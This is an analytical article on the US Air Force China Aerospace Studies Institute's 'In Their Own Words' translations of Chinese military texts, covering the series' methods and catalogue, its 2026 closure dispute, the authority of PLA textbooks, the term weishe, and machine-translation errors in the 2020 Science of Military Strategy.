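# The China Aerospace Studies Institute's "In Their Own Words" translations of Chinese military texts

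## The institute, the series and how its translations are made

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) is a United States Air Force research institute that studies China's air, space and missile forces. It is part of Air University, the service's centre for officer education in Montgomery, Alabama. "In Their Own Words" is its series of Chinese documents translated into English. Since about 2020 CASI has released military textbooks, laws, Communist Party resolutions, speeches and articles in the series, all free to download. They help readers who don't know Chinese understand how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks. The PLA is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party and includes all of the country's military services. In September 2026 CASI announced that it was closing, and the future of the series is uncertain.

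CASI began work in 2017, and General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then the Air Force's chief of staff, signed its formal charter in July 2021. Its researchers use mainly open sources in Chinese to study the PLA Air Force, the Rocket Force (which runs the land-based missiles), the flying arms of the navy and army, the military space and cyber forces, and the industry that supports them. They also brief commanders and teach a three-day course on the PLA, and translation has always been secondary to this work.

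Many of the military books in the series come from two Chinese institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main research institution for military theory, and the PLA National Defense University is its senior officer school. Both have published editions of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that teaches senior officers how to plan and conduct war at the highest level. The Academy's editions date from 1987, 2001 and 2013, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, and the university's latest is from 2020. Doctrine, meaning the binding rules by which forces fight, is much harder to get. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, issued trial guidelines on joint operations, but the PLA has not released the full text, according to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (2026) by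 the China analyst Lyle Morris. Outsiders therefore mostly read the textbooks.

### Why CASI started the series

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) gave its reason for the translations in a short launch notice, *In Their Own Words*. It wrote that the Party and the PLA think of Chinese characters as "their first cipher, their first line of defense" in keeping their ideas from the West, and that translation would break this cipher. Its stated goal was to get the most information to the most people so that they could make better decisions and plans.

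Few American officers read Chinese, so most cannot read a book even when it is on open sale in Beijing. It is less clear that the PLA regards its own script as a cipher, and CASI cites no Chinese source for the idea. The idea also fits only part of the series that followed, since the Chinese government itself issues its defence white papers (official statements of policy) in English. CASI posted the 2015 one with the Chinese and English together, paragraph by paragraph.

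The notice is undated, but its position on CASI's list of the series helps date it. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, and the notice is at the bottom, a few entries below China's Coast Guard Law, which CASI cannot have posted before China adopted it on 22 January 2021. Premier Li Keqiang's report of 5 March 2021 is only three entries higher. The series therefore probably launched in 2020 or the first weeks of 2021, before CASI had its charter.

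Americans had translated PLA writing long before this. The US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service published English translations of foreign news and articles, and Western authors on the Chinese military relied heavily on them in the 1990s. In 1998 the US National Defense University's press published Pillsbury's *Chinese Views of Future Warfare*, a collection of PLA writers in English. The university's president wrote in the foreword that foreigners could now buy Chinese military books and subscribe to journals that had been closed to them. The government's translation service has since stopped serving the public, and Morris wants the Library of Congress to help revive it. He also describes Chinese journals and service newspapers becoming unavailable to foreigners. He counts CASI among a handful of US military institutes that still help to make up for the loss.

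### From Chinese text to free download

CASI has published no criteria for choosing which texts to translate. The closest it comes is a one-sentence statement of purpose that it prints with most of the translations, for instance on its *In their Own Words* page for *Science of Campaigns*, a PLA textbook on large operations. In it, CASI says it aims for texts with "thoughtful, clearly articulated, authoritative foreign perspectives on approaches to warfare". CASI does not define "authoritative" or explain who judges it. The word "foreign" is a little odd, since one would expect "Chinese", and may be left over from a partner's series with a wider scope.

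That partner was Project Everest, a strategy consultancy founded by graduates of the Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies. Jacobsen, in *Project Everest Announces Inaugural Press Publication Series*, introduced its series as "In Their Own Words: Foreign Military Thought". Two overlapping series therefore shared a name, and *Science of Campaigns* belongs to both. Project Everest oversaw the translation of that book alongside CASI, and also oversaw publication of the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*.

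In the launch notice, CASI described its translation method as "a mix of expert human inputs and machine translation" and promised to release documents as it finished them. It thanked Project Everest, "the CASI team at BluePath Labs" (a contractor), and the China Maritime Studies Institute, which it calls "big brother" in Chinese. That institute is CASI's older counterpart at the Naval War College and publishes its own annotated translations.

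Machine output needs post-editing, in which a person corrects it against the Chinese. CASI's staff and BluePath Labs presumably share this work, but CASI doesn't say who does what. It also rarely says how much correction a text received, so for most titles readers can't tell whether a linguist checked every line or only skimmed the translation. The clearest exception is the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. On its web page for that translation, CASI says its own automated engine produced the text and tells readers to expect "inconsistencies and errors".

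A fluent machine translation can look just like a careful translation. A human translator who is unsure of a term may leave a note, but translation software usually picks a word without showing the reader that the term is uncertain.

In the last step, CASI posts a free PDF on its public website, with no registration required. It also mails free printed copies of its full reports, but most of the shorter pieces exist only as PDFs.

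### What comes with the text

CASI introduces most translations with a standard text. It begins with the aim of helping "non-Mandarin speaking audiences access and understand Chinese thinking", followed by thanks to those who helped and the sentence about authoritative perspectives. Many pages also include a disclaimer that publication does not mean any US government organisation approves of the contents.

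The block has changed over time. On the page for *Science of Campaigns*, CASI named all three helpers. Later, on pages such as the one for an article on "language confrontation", it thanked only "all of those involved". By 2026, the page for *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a textbook on missile operations, had no thanks, and CASI had added that it publishes "solely for the exchange and stimulation of ideas". Losing the thanks makes the translations slightly harder to judge, because they were often the only clue to who had worked on a text. CASI has not always taken much care with the block either. Its page for the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* has a disclaimer about views expressed "in JIPA", the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, which is a different Air University publication.

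CASI explains little about the texts themselves on these pages, and the amount varies. The fullest explanation is probably the paragraph on the page for *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*, where CASI names the Academy of Military Sciences as the source, mentions high-level review, and places the book after the 1987 and 2001 editions. The page for *Science of Campaigns* has a few lines on who wrote the book and who studies it. The page for the article on language confrontation has only the standard block and a link.

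CASI released its English translation of *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* in early 2026 without giving the book's age on the release page, so a newcomer could easily take it for a current manual. Morris dates the book to 2004, when the PLA's missile force was still called the Second Artillery. Reforms that began in 2015 made the force a full service and renamed it the Rocket Force.

CASI has offered some more general help, but it isn't attached to the textbooks, so readers have to look for it. CASI compiled a guide to PLA terms for training, exercises and education because, it says, Chinese military dictionaries tend to give direct translations that make little sense in an American setting. The series has a similar guide to the vocabulary of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military development. In one entry on the series list, CASI cautions that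 *Science of Military Strategy* is "not a bible of Chinese strategic thinking".

### What is in the catalogue

In August 2026, CASI's list of the series showed a little over 40 entries. This is an undercount, because entries with identical introductory wording seem to appear only once. Adding the titles found in CASI's search results and quarterly updates brings the total to about 50. The translations are grouped below based on their titles and short descriptions, so the counts are approximate. The dates are those of the Chinese texts.

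| Kind | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Party and state documents | More than 20 | AI development plan (2017), defence white paper (2019), Coast Guard Law (2021), Party congress report (2022), interim rules on generative AI (2023), national security white paper (2025) |
| Textbooks and other military books | About a dozen | *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004), *Science of Campaigns* (2006), *Science of Military Strategy* (2013 and 2020), *Air Force Tactical Logistics* |
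| Articles, speeches and reports | About ten | An article on the future of air warfare, a Xinhua news agency text on Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan (2022), two Fudan University reports on cyberspace (2020) |
| Technical research | At least one | A paper on intelligent planning of on-orbit satellite servicing |
| Reference guides and oddities | A handful | The guides to PLA terms, a paper from a Japanese air force research centre (2021) |

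The textbooks made the series known, but they are a minority of its titles. Nearly half the catalogue consists of Party and state documents, many of which have little to do with "approaches to warfare". CASI's *ITOW* page for Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 Party congress still includes the sentence about warfare. A looser rule, such as "whatever helps an American officer understand China", would describe the list better.

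CASI clearly chose some texts because of the news. Four entries date from August 2022, when Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan: the Chinese foreign ministry's countermeasures, an article on the PLA's encirclement exercises, a government white paper on Taiwan and the Xinhua text. CASI seems to have chosen the military books for other reasons. One of them is *Lectures on Joint Campaign Information Operations*, a 438-page work from 2009 that faculty at the PLA National Defense University wrote for its courses for commanders and staff officers. The Washington Times (2021) called it an "internal PLA report" that revealed Chinese plans, though course lectures are rather different from an internal report. Another of the books, *China's Aerospace Security Strategic Concept*, covers the country's aims, principles and capabilities in air and space.

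CASI did not translate everything in the series. On its *In Their Own Words* page, it marks the 2017 AI development plan "Not a CASI product" and thanks DigiChina, a project of Stanford University and the think tank New America, for permission to repost it. A translation of ethical norms for AI came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and a draft of a national plan came from Pekingnology, a newsletter by an employee of Xinhua. Because a university team's translation may appear a few lines from a machine translation on the list, readers can infer very little about a translation's method from the series name.

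Those borrowed texts also make up much of the series' material specifically about AI. The 2017 plan, the ethical norms, the 2023 rules on generative AI and a 2025 action plan for global AI governance are all civilian policy documents. Readers looking for the PLA's own ideas about AI in war have to turn to passages in the military textbooks and articles.

### Output and readers

The series has grown slowly of late, according to CASI's quarterly updates. *CASI Quarterly update #3 for 2025* (2025) lists two translations, the action plan for AI governance and the national security white paper. CASI added one in the last quarter of the year, a set of lectures on the military geography of the Taiwan Strait. *CASI Quarterly update #1 for 2026* (2026) lists two, the air warfare article and the missile textbook, and *CASI Quarterly update #2 for 2026* (2026) lists one, *Legal Warfare*. That is six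 translations in a year, out of roughly 50 publications of all kinds. The count does not reflect the work involved, since a textbook takes far more work to translate than a news article.

Staffing may have affected the pace. CASI lost two education posts to cuts in 2025, and a government shutdown took up about half of the year's last quarter. In early 2026 it told readers that "things are up in the air right now" with its positions and people.

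The institute has published readership figures only for its website as a whole. In *CASI Quarterly update #4 for 2025* (2025), it reported nearly 80,000 visitors over the year, more than 50,000 downloads of articles and reports, and more than 1,200 printed copies sent out. CASI does not say how many of those downloads were translations, and the site hosts much else, so the 50,000 figure should not be read as the audience for PLA textbooks.

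### The closure dispute

On the evening of 22 September 2026, CASI posted a notice that it was closing. The Chinese news site Guancha covered it the next day in 山猫 (2026), *经费停拨，美军对华智库CASI将正式关闭* (roughly, "Funding stopped, US military's China think tank CASI to close"). According to the article, CASI announced "with great regret" that Air University had decided to close it and that all its positions would be unfunded from 1 October. CASI promised to do its best to meet its commitments until March 2027, to keep looking for ways to pay its staff, and to keep publishing articles and reports. After March, the researchers would have to find other jobs. CASI also cancelled its tenth-anniversary event, planned for February 2027.

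CASI's director said the move would effectively end the institute, while the Air Force maintained that the mission would continue, Scanlon reported in *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute* (2026). Federal News Network's *Air Force to dismantle its premiere China Aerospace Studies Institute* (2026), published within minutes of that article, treated the closure as settled and presented the Air Force's assurance about the mission as an earlier statement.

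Both sides could be right in a narrow sense. CASI has some uniformed members as well as civilians, including majors on one-year fellowships, and an office of only uniformed members could keep the name and some of the teaching. But it seems unlikely to keep up a translation series, because officers on one-year postings would have to choose the Chinese texts and check the English, and few of them would know enough Chinese.

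On 4 November, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Ro Khanna, its senior Democrat, wrote to Air Force Secretary Troy Meink to ask for a briefing. In its statement on the letter, *Moolenaar, Khanna Seek Answers on Air Force Changes* (2026), the committee warned that losing in-house experts could force the government to rely on "costly outside contractors". That would be less of a change for the translations, since the contractor BluePath Labs has worked on them from the start. The staff who know which Chinese books are worth translating would be harder to replace.

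The most recent report on the dispute, Scanlon's *Lawmakers press Air Force on civilian cuts at China aerospace institute* (6 November 2026), describes the lawmakers as still seeking answers about the decision to cut all the civilian posts. The public argument has been about research and expertise in general. Neither the committee's statement nor Guancha's account of the closing notice mentions the translations, so it is unclear whether anyone will add to them after March 2027 or keep the existing ones online.

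## The campaign, missile and space textbooks and how much authority they carry

Four books in the series, on missiles, campaigns, space operations and strategy, deal with how the PLA plans to fight. All four are textbooks for officers.

| Book | Chinese publisher and date | Intended readers | English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* | PLA Press, 2004 | Probably missile officers | CASI, early 2026, no translator named |
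| *Science of Campaigns*, second edition | PLA National Defense University Press, 2006 | Officers at senior academies | Project Everest with CASI |
| *Lectures on the Science of Space Operations* | Academy of Military Sciences, 2012 | Postgraduate students of military science | CASI, 2022, no translator named |
| *Science of Military Strategy*, third edition | Military Science Press (the Academy's publishing house), 2013 | Mid-career officers on master's-level courses | Project Everest with CASI, 2021 |

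The missile book's readership is a guess based on its subject, because CASI's release page does not describe the book. Library catalogues list the English edition of the space book under its Chinese editors, as Jiang and Wang (2022), *Lectures on the science of space operations*.

### What the books teach

*Science of Campaigns* covers the level of war between a single battle and a country's overall strategy. A campaign is a group of battles that a commander fights under one plan for one purpose, such as cutting off an island's trade. PLA theorists sort campaigns into types, which officers study in advance. American officials describe Chinese options in a similar way. According to War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, the Pentagon's scenarios for a Chinese attack on Taiwan include a "joint firepower strike campaign", with precision strikes on the island's defences and leaders, and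 a "joint blockade campaign". "Joint" means that several services fight together.

The *Science of Military Strategy* has a much wider scope. In *China's Changing Approach to Military Strategy*, the MIT political scientist Taylor Fravel (2016) compared the 2013 edition with the 2001 edition and found that its thinking had evolved but was not revolutionary. The Academy's authors kept older ideas and adapted them to new circumstances. One such idea is "active defence", the principle that China does not start wars but may attack once one has begun. Another main theme is depth. They expect the PLA to operate across a larger area than before because China's overseas interests are growing, military technology is advancing and potential enemies are changing their posture. The book was also unusually open about cyber forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PLA Strategy Now Openly Touts Cyber Forces*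 reports the analyst Joe McReynolds's finding that it described, for the first time, China's network warfare forces and how they divide the work.

The space lectures are part of a 65-volume set that the Academy issued for its master's students between 2011 and 2013, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-China Competition in Space*. One subject of the lectures is "space deterrence". The Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* describes this as displaying space forces and the will to use them, so that an opponent gives up its goals or fights a smaller war. Cheng (2011), in *Chinese Views on Deterrence*, described the argument in earlier PLA articles that satellites are expensive and fragile, so a country can threaten its opponent's satellites and make the opponent consider whether Taiwan is worth the cost of replacing them.

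*China's Incomplete Military Transformation* (2015), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes the missile textbook as a detailed volume on virtually every kind of missile force operation, from deterrence actions to conventional missile strikes and nuclear counterattack. The term "nuclear counterattack" fits China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first because it assumes that an enemy has already used one, a condition that "conventional missile strike" does not imply. The names of campaigns are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do in a crisis, but they show which situations missile officers learned to plan for.

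### Why analysts rely on them

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, sponsored the RAND report and released it on 11 February 2015. RAND's researchers looked for weaknesses in the PLA and explained which Chinese books they trusted and why.

They rated *Science of Campaigns* highest. To the best of their knowledge, its 2000 and 2006 editions and a 2002 study guide were "the most authoritative publicly available sources" on how the PLA thinks about campaigns. They judged the *Science of Military Strategy* separately and described it slightly less strongly, as "authoritative representations of PLA thinking" on strategy. They called the missile book important but did not rank it.

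The case for treating these textbooks as authoritative rests largely on who studies them. RAND describes the *Science of Military Strategy* as a core text for the mid-career officers from whom the PLA will choose its future generals. CASI writes that almost all officers in the PLA's senior academies study *Science of Campaigns*. These officers may well still use the books' categories when they plan real operations years later.

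This readership also makes large-scale deception unlikely. The PLA knows that foreigners read its publications, and it may include some passages to influence them. But RAND judged it "extremely unlikely" that the PLA could use this whole literature mainly to deceive outsiders, because it would mislead its own officers too. That argument seems sound for textbooks, though it does not rule out omissions. RAND expected unclassified Chinese publications to leave out the most sensitive weaknesses, which officers can learn about in classified courses. A plan that appears in one of the four books is therefore decent evidence that the PLA teaches it, but readers can conclude very little from a plan's absence.

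RAND also compared the PLA's accounts of itself with outside assessments, including those of the American, Japanese and Taiwanese governments, and found substantial overlap. For example, both the PLA and outsiders thought the PLA's command structure needed reform. RAND tried to leave out assessments that relied on the same Chinese texts, because their agreement would have confirmed nothing.

Some specialists also value how the Academy writes the *Science of Military Strategy*. The 2013 edition had 35 authors under Major General Shou Xiaosong. Taiwan in Perspective, a website that offered the Chinese text for download, quotes McReynolds's view that the writing process produces "something approaching an authoritative consensus within the PLA". The site also quotes the analyst Peter Mattis, who distrusts anyone who ranks *Unrestricted Warfare* above the *Science of Military Strategy*. *Unrestricted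 Warfare* is much better known in the West, but it was written by two air force colonels and has only their authority behind it. However, committee authors who disagree may settle on vague wording.

Specialists were using these books long before CASI released them in English. RAND's researchers cited the missile book in 2015, eleven years before the translation appeared. *Science of Campaigns* then existed only in Chinese, according to Taiwan in Perspective, and the English version of the 2001 strategy book was hard to find. The translations have mainly let people who can't read Chinese check what specialists tell them.

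### Textbooks and doctrine

None of the four books is doctrine. The PLA calls its doctrinal publications on campaigns *gangyao*, which RAND translates as "campaign outlines" or "campaign essentials". RAND wrote that the campaign books "are not doctrinal publications", but it believed that the outlines had informed the books and that the books very likely reflected official views.

*Science of Campaigns* probably agrees with the outlines, but this is an inference. It was written by instructors at the PLA National Defense University, who probably know the outlines and would have little reason to teach something that contradicts them. But a textbook also includes history, theory and its writers' proposals, and an outsider who has never seen the outlines cannot tell exactly which sentences come from them.

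Fravel similarly cautions that the *Science of Military Strategy* is not China's official policy, strategy or doctrine. He values it as the joint work of many of the Academy's strategists and calls the 2013 edition "an essential source" for understanding how Chinese thinking is changing. The book shows how influential officers discuss strategy, but readers need other evidence to show that China's leaders adopted a particular idea.

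CASI goes further on its release page, calling the book "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy" and saying it "documents the codified current PRC strategy". "Codified" suggests binding rules, which is incompatible with Fravel's reading. "Current" was also doubtful by 2021, when the English version of this 2013 book came out. The high-level review and CASI's report that the topic was a priority for the whole PLA in 2011 are grounds for calling the book "authoritative", but not "codified". CASI's warning elsewhere that the book is "not a bible" is closer to Fravel's view.

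CASI describes the other books more modestly. It calls *Science of Campaigns* "a core document for Chinese military officer education", which matches RAND's account. It calls the space lectures a "fundamental reference and teaching document", written by Academy faculty with help from the former General Staff Department, the services and key academies, and adds that they were the first comprehensive study of their kind. That makes the book valuable, but perhaps also less settled than the others. The Academy had revised its strategy textbook twice by 2013, while the space lectures had no earlier edition.

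The safest claims to base on these textbooks are about what the PLA teaches. A textbook and some evidence that officers study it are enough to show that the PLA teaches officers to plan blockades in a particular way, but showing that PLA doctrine requires this takes a source closer to the outlines.

### What their age costs

All four books are older than the reorganisation of the PLA that began in 2015. RAND ranked *Science of Campaigns* against the sources available in early 2015, and warned in the same report that the PLA would revise its doctrine as its organisation changed.

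The passages about organisation are the most outdated. RAND's researchers read the newspapers of seven military regions, which were then the PLA's main territorial commands. The reforms replaced those regions with five theatre commands, whose job is to lead the services together in war. A book published in 2006 is therefore not a safe guide to who would command a blockade of Taiwan.

The space lectures are at least two reorganisations out of date. The General Staff Department, which helped with the book, no longer exists. At the end of 2015 the PLA created a Strategic Support Force to run its space and cyber units, then dissolved it in 2024. By 2026 a new Aerospace Force was responsible for military space operations, according to *PLA Aerospace Power*, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's introduction to China's air, space and missile forces.

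The missile book has the largest gap, 22 years between the Chinese text and its English translation. China's missile force has since changed its weapons and its name. In 2015, RAND listed a ballistic missile designed to hit American aircraft carriers among China's recent deployments. The book's advice on targets and numbers of missiles was written for a smaller, less capable force. Its general ideas about how missiles put pressure on an enemy may have lasted better, but readers need a later source to confirm each one.

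### One word: *weishe*

*Weishe* (威慑, roughly "way-shuh") appears in the 2001 and 2013 editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, and in its 2022 congress report the Communist Party told the PLA to build a strong "strategic *weishe*" force. The term is usually translated as "deterrence", the word the PLA's own translators chose for the 2005 English version of the 2001 edition.

The American strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, a threat that keeps an opponent from doing something, from compellence, a threat that makes an opponent do something. Cheng argues that *weishe* covers both. He cites a PLA encyclopedia that defines a strategy of *weishe* as displaying or threatening military power "in order to compel an opponent to submit". A 2011 PLA dictionary of military terms lists both offensive and defensive strategies of *weishe*.

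Cheng illustrates the problem with a sentence from the 2005 English edition that gives deterrence two roles. The first, "to dissuade the opponent from doing something through deterrence", matches ordinary English usage. The second, "to persuade the opponent what ought to be done through deterrence", makes little sense if deterrence means preventing an action, and a reader might dismiss it as clumsy translation. Both roles make sense if "deterrence" is replaced with "coercion", because a country can coerce an opponent into stopping or into acting.

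The change also affects the end of the sentence, where both roles require the opponent "to submit to the deterrer's volition". If the word means deterrence, the country making the threat could just want to be left alone, but if it means coercion, that country could also be demanding territory or a change of government. For example, if a PLA author recommends missile tests near Taiwan for the sake of *weishe*, deterrence would mean warning Taiwan against declaring independence, while coercion might also mean forcing it into talks on Beijing's terms. An American official could reasonably respond to the warning with reassurance, but that would do little against an attempt to force talks.

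English translators have not settled on one translation of 慑 (*she*). RAND's source list includes a 2005 book on missiles whose Chinese title uses the character twice. RAND's English title translates the first use as "intimidation" and the second, which is part of the word *weishe*, as "deterrence."

Replacing "deterrence" with "coercion" everywhere would cause the opposite mistake, because PLA authors often do mean prevention. Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, leaves the word in Chinese and interprets it from context. He notes that the PLA National Defense University's 2020 textbook uses the term for activities ranging from displays of weapons to warning strikes. Few English speakers would call a missile strike deterrence. Someone reading only the English can still check whether the author wants the opponent to stop something or to do something.

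### Recent studies that use the translations

Rice's article, in a Marine Corps University Press journal, shows how analysts use these books. He draws on the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* and the space lectures, among other texts, to argue that China has a system of strategic coercion with five parts: nuclear, conventional, space, information and "People's War", meaning mass mobilisation.

He cites two pages of CASI's translation of the 2013 book for the claim that *weishe* developed in three stages. In the first, Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping used war preparations, nuclear weapons and mass mobilisation to keep wars on China's borders from spreading into China. In the second, Jiang Zemin raised *weishe* to the level of national strategy. In the third, which began in Hu Jintao's later years and continued under Xi Jinping, the emphasis moved to usable conventional forces, and *weishe*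 came to include space and information.

The translation is strong evidence of how the Academy presented this history in 2013. It is weaker evidence for the third stage, which Rice extends to the present, because Xi had led the Party for only about a year when the book appeared. Rice uses newer texts elsewhere in the article, but the translation is the only source he gives for his table of the three stages.

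Rice's claim that the PLA applies *weishe* in peacetime, in crises and during war is better supported. He cites both CASI's translation of the 2013 book and the Chinese text of the 2020 textbook. Two PLA institutions wrote those books seven years apart, so the idea is unlikely to be one author's theory or a short-lived view.

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), a November 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, revisits RAND's question about the PLA's weaknesses. It combines written sources with interviews of military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. In the acknowledgements, the three thank the scholar Andrew Erickson for suggesting documents, including translations from the China Maritime Studies Institute. The acknowledgements do not mention CASI, but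 they are only a rough guide to what the report cites.

Their findings also show why textbooks should be read alongside other evidence. The PLA was teaching joint campaigns from *Science of Campaigns* in 2006, and it has since created permanent joint commands. Jones and colleagues still expect it to struggle with joint operations in a major war, because officers would have to change how they command and cooperate. They also expect it to have trouble finding and striking targets it had not planned for.

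## Science of Military Strategy 2020, its machine translation and its section on AI

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is much less out of date than the four older textbooks. It was revised after the main PLA reforms and covers artificial intelligence, which PLA teaching texts had only just begun to do. The translation is a problem for English readers because CASI's software produced it, and some of the worst errors are in its AI vocabulary.

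### Which book it is

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* comes from the PLA National Defense University, though readers often mistake it for the next edition of the Academy of Military Sciences' 2013 book. The university published its own books under the same title in 1999 and 2015, according to the Jamestown Foundation. It revised the 2015 book in May 2017 and again in August 2020, and CASI translated the 2020 revision.

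If an idea appears in the 2020 book but not the 2013 one, the PLA's thinking may have changed, or the two groups of authors may have disagreed. Comparing the 2020 text with the university's 2017 revision avoids this problem. The Academy may not publish another edition. PLA contacts have suggested to American researchers that the university now handles strategy while the Academy works on lower levels of war.

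CASI adds to the confusion by calling both the 2013 and 2020 books "a capstone document" on their release pages.

The chief editor was Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then the university's deputy commandant. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and Xiao's drafting team coordinated their work, so the book reads as a single work. It has 25 chapters in three parts: general theory, the conduct of war and deterrence, and the development of each service.

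Science of Military Strategy 2020 is 452 pages long, only ten more than the 2017 revision. It adds one chapter, on joint logistics, and new sections on reconnaissance and early warning, operations in distant seas, and political work in wartime. It also rewrites the chapter on the People's Armed Police, which had taken over the coast guard in 2018. According to the postscript, the Central Military Commission had set new "military strategic guidelines", China's formal military strategy. The Commission has not published its recent guidelines, so the textbook is valuable, even though it is not doctrine, because its authors had probably seen them.

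### Errors in the English

CASI released the translation in January 2022. Its staff tried to make the machine-translated text accurate and readable, and they asked readers to report mistakes.

The English text has "Zkey positionIAN" where it should have ZHUBIAN, the romanised Chinese for "chief editor". Most likely an editor disliked "hub" as the translation of some Chinese term and replaced it with "key position" throughout the file without limiting the search to whole words, which also changed the letters HUB in ZHUBIAN. Someone therefore probably corrected the machine's vocabulary, but at least partly in bulk, without reading each result.

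The translation also garbles Sun Tzu's line about knowing the enemy and knowing yourself, one of the most famous sentences in Chinese military writing. Classical Chinese often leaves out words that English needs, which makes it hard to translate for software trained mainly on modern text. This error does little harm because so many readers already know the line, but a similar error in an obscure classical quotation could go unnoticed.

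Errors that read fluently are more dangerous. *Junshi douzheng* (军事斗争) appears as "Military Conflict" on the contents page and as "Military Struggle" in a running header. The PLA uses this term for much more than fighting. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has a separate version of the chapter on deterrence, *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8*, with the Chinese beside the English. The chapter defines strategic deterrence as a form of *junshi douzheng* and adds that a country can practise it in peacetime. In CASI's English, deterrence becomes a form of "military conflict", as if the two sides were already fighting. A reader could easily take a chapter on long-term competition for a chapter on combat.

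The translation error that matters most for AI is the phrase "military intelligence", which CASI uses for the military use of AI. An English reader will think of spies and intercepted messages. Chinese has separate words for the two ideas, *zhineng* (智能) for mental ability and *qingbao* (情报) for the information that spies collect. On page 185, CASI's translation has "military intelligence" where the Jamestown Foundation has "rapid development of military intelligentization". About thirty pages later, the book's new section on reconnaissance does discuss collecting and distributing intelligence in the usual military sense.

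| Chinese | CASI's English | Another English version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 主编 (*zhubian*) | "Zkey positionIAN" | None compared | Chief editor |
| 军事斗争 (*junshi douzheng*) | "Military conflict" in the contents and on page 126 | "Military struggle" (Jamestown Foundation, CSIS) | Military competition of all kinds, including deterrence in peacetime |
| 智能化 (*zhinenghua*), of the military | "Military intelligence" on page 185 | "Military intelligentization" (Jamestown Foundation) | The spread of AI and autonomous systems through the armed forces |
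| 国情军情 (*guoqing junqing*) | "National conditions and military conditions" on page 128 | "National and military intelligence" (CSIS) | The situation of the country and its armed forces |

CASI's machine translation of the last phrase is better. *Junqing* can mean military intelligence, as it does in the Chinese name for MI6, but this passage is about types of deterrence that suit a country's particular circumstances, so "military intelligence" makes no sense here.

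### How to check a passage

CASI kept the Chinese edition's page numbers and footnotes in the English text, so a reader who doubts a sentence can find the same page in the Chinese book and show it to someone who knows the language. The page numbers also let readers who don't know Chinese look up passages that specialists cite from the original. The Jamestown Foundation article, for instance, gives page references for most of the changes it describes.

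The CSIS page makes the deterrence chapter even easier to check, but this second translation contains errors. It gives "two important conditions" for successful deterrence where the Chinese gives one, and it leaves out a sentence describing the two sides in a war as a "unity of contradictions", a phrase from Marxist philosophy. Readers who have only the English would find it almost impossible to detect such an omission.

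A more serious loss comes in the passage on wartime. The Chinese authors write that deterrence can show strength "through military strikes" and subdue the enemy "with a small battle", adapting Sun Tzu's ideal of subduing an enemy without any battle. CSIS translates this as "in a small battle to win the war", which loses the allusion, and leaves the strikes out of that sentence. The next sentence does give "surgical" strikes in a local war as an example of deterrence, but someone quoting only the first would miss how violent this kind of deterrence can be.

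Some errors may arise before translation, when software turns a scanned page into text. The Chinese title on the CSIS page has 战赂 instead of 战略 ("strategy"), because the second character has been replaced by a similar-looking one that means "bribe". Further down, the scan has damaged the word for "idea", and the English beside it describes the "fear of nuclear deterrence" emerging after Hiroshima, where the original evidently said "idea". CASI's translation software may have had the same problem if it worked from a scan.

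### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

*Science of Military Strategy 2020* relies on two terms in its account of AI. Informatized warfare (*xinxihua*) is war organised around networks, sensors and data. Intelligentized warfare (*zhinenghua*) is war shaped by artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. PLA writers describe a progression from mechanised forces, which rely on engines and armour, to informatized and then intelligentized ones. For example, a mechanised destroyer has to find a target with its own radar, while an informatized one can receive the target's position from a satellite. In an intelligentized fleet, software might compare hundreds of possible targets and send drones after the most important.

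The Jamestown Foundation notes that "intelligentization" covers robotics, biotechnology, nanotechnology, hypersonic weapons and the analysis of very large data sets as well as AI, so a passage that uses the term is not always about AI.

The stages also overlap, since AI needs data from the sensors and networks of the earlier stage. In its chapter on war planning, *Science of Military Strategy 2020* describes the wars China should expect as "informatized local wars". "Local" means limited in area and aims, and would include a war over Taiwan. The book adds on page 185 that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent" (in the Jamestown Foundation's translation, which uses "informationized" for "informatized"). It thus presents AI as a growing feature of a kind of war the PLA had already described.

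Other chapters, including those on the individual services, also discuss AI. The 2017 section on naval equipment covered mechanized and informatized systems, and the 2020 revision adds a need for progress on "intelligentized equipment". Most of the chapters on individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. The new logistics chapter calls for unmanned and intelligentized support.

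AI has a smaller part in the deterrence chapter. *Science of Military Strategy 2020* recommends that China concentrate on the same five kinds of deterrence that appear in Rice's account, none of which is AI. The chapter mentions AI mainly as a technology that revives people's war by making its forms more flexible and varied.

### The section on the "intelligent domain"

*Science of Military Strategy 2020* covers AI most directly on pages 174 to 180 of the Chinese edition, in a section on the "intelligent domain". The section's placement in the chapter "Military Struggle in New Domains" implies that AI is an arena, like space or the seabed, in which countries compete for advantage. The war-planning and service chapters instead treat AI as an ingredient in every arena. Both views are reasonable, but the first lets one ask which country is ahead, while in the second AI matters only through what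 it does for ships, missiles and headquarters.

The section's five recommendations cover planning, core technology, military theory, civil-military integration and the balancing of priorities. They are mostly about building up AI forces, and much less about how a commander should fight a battle.

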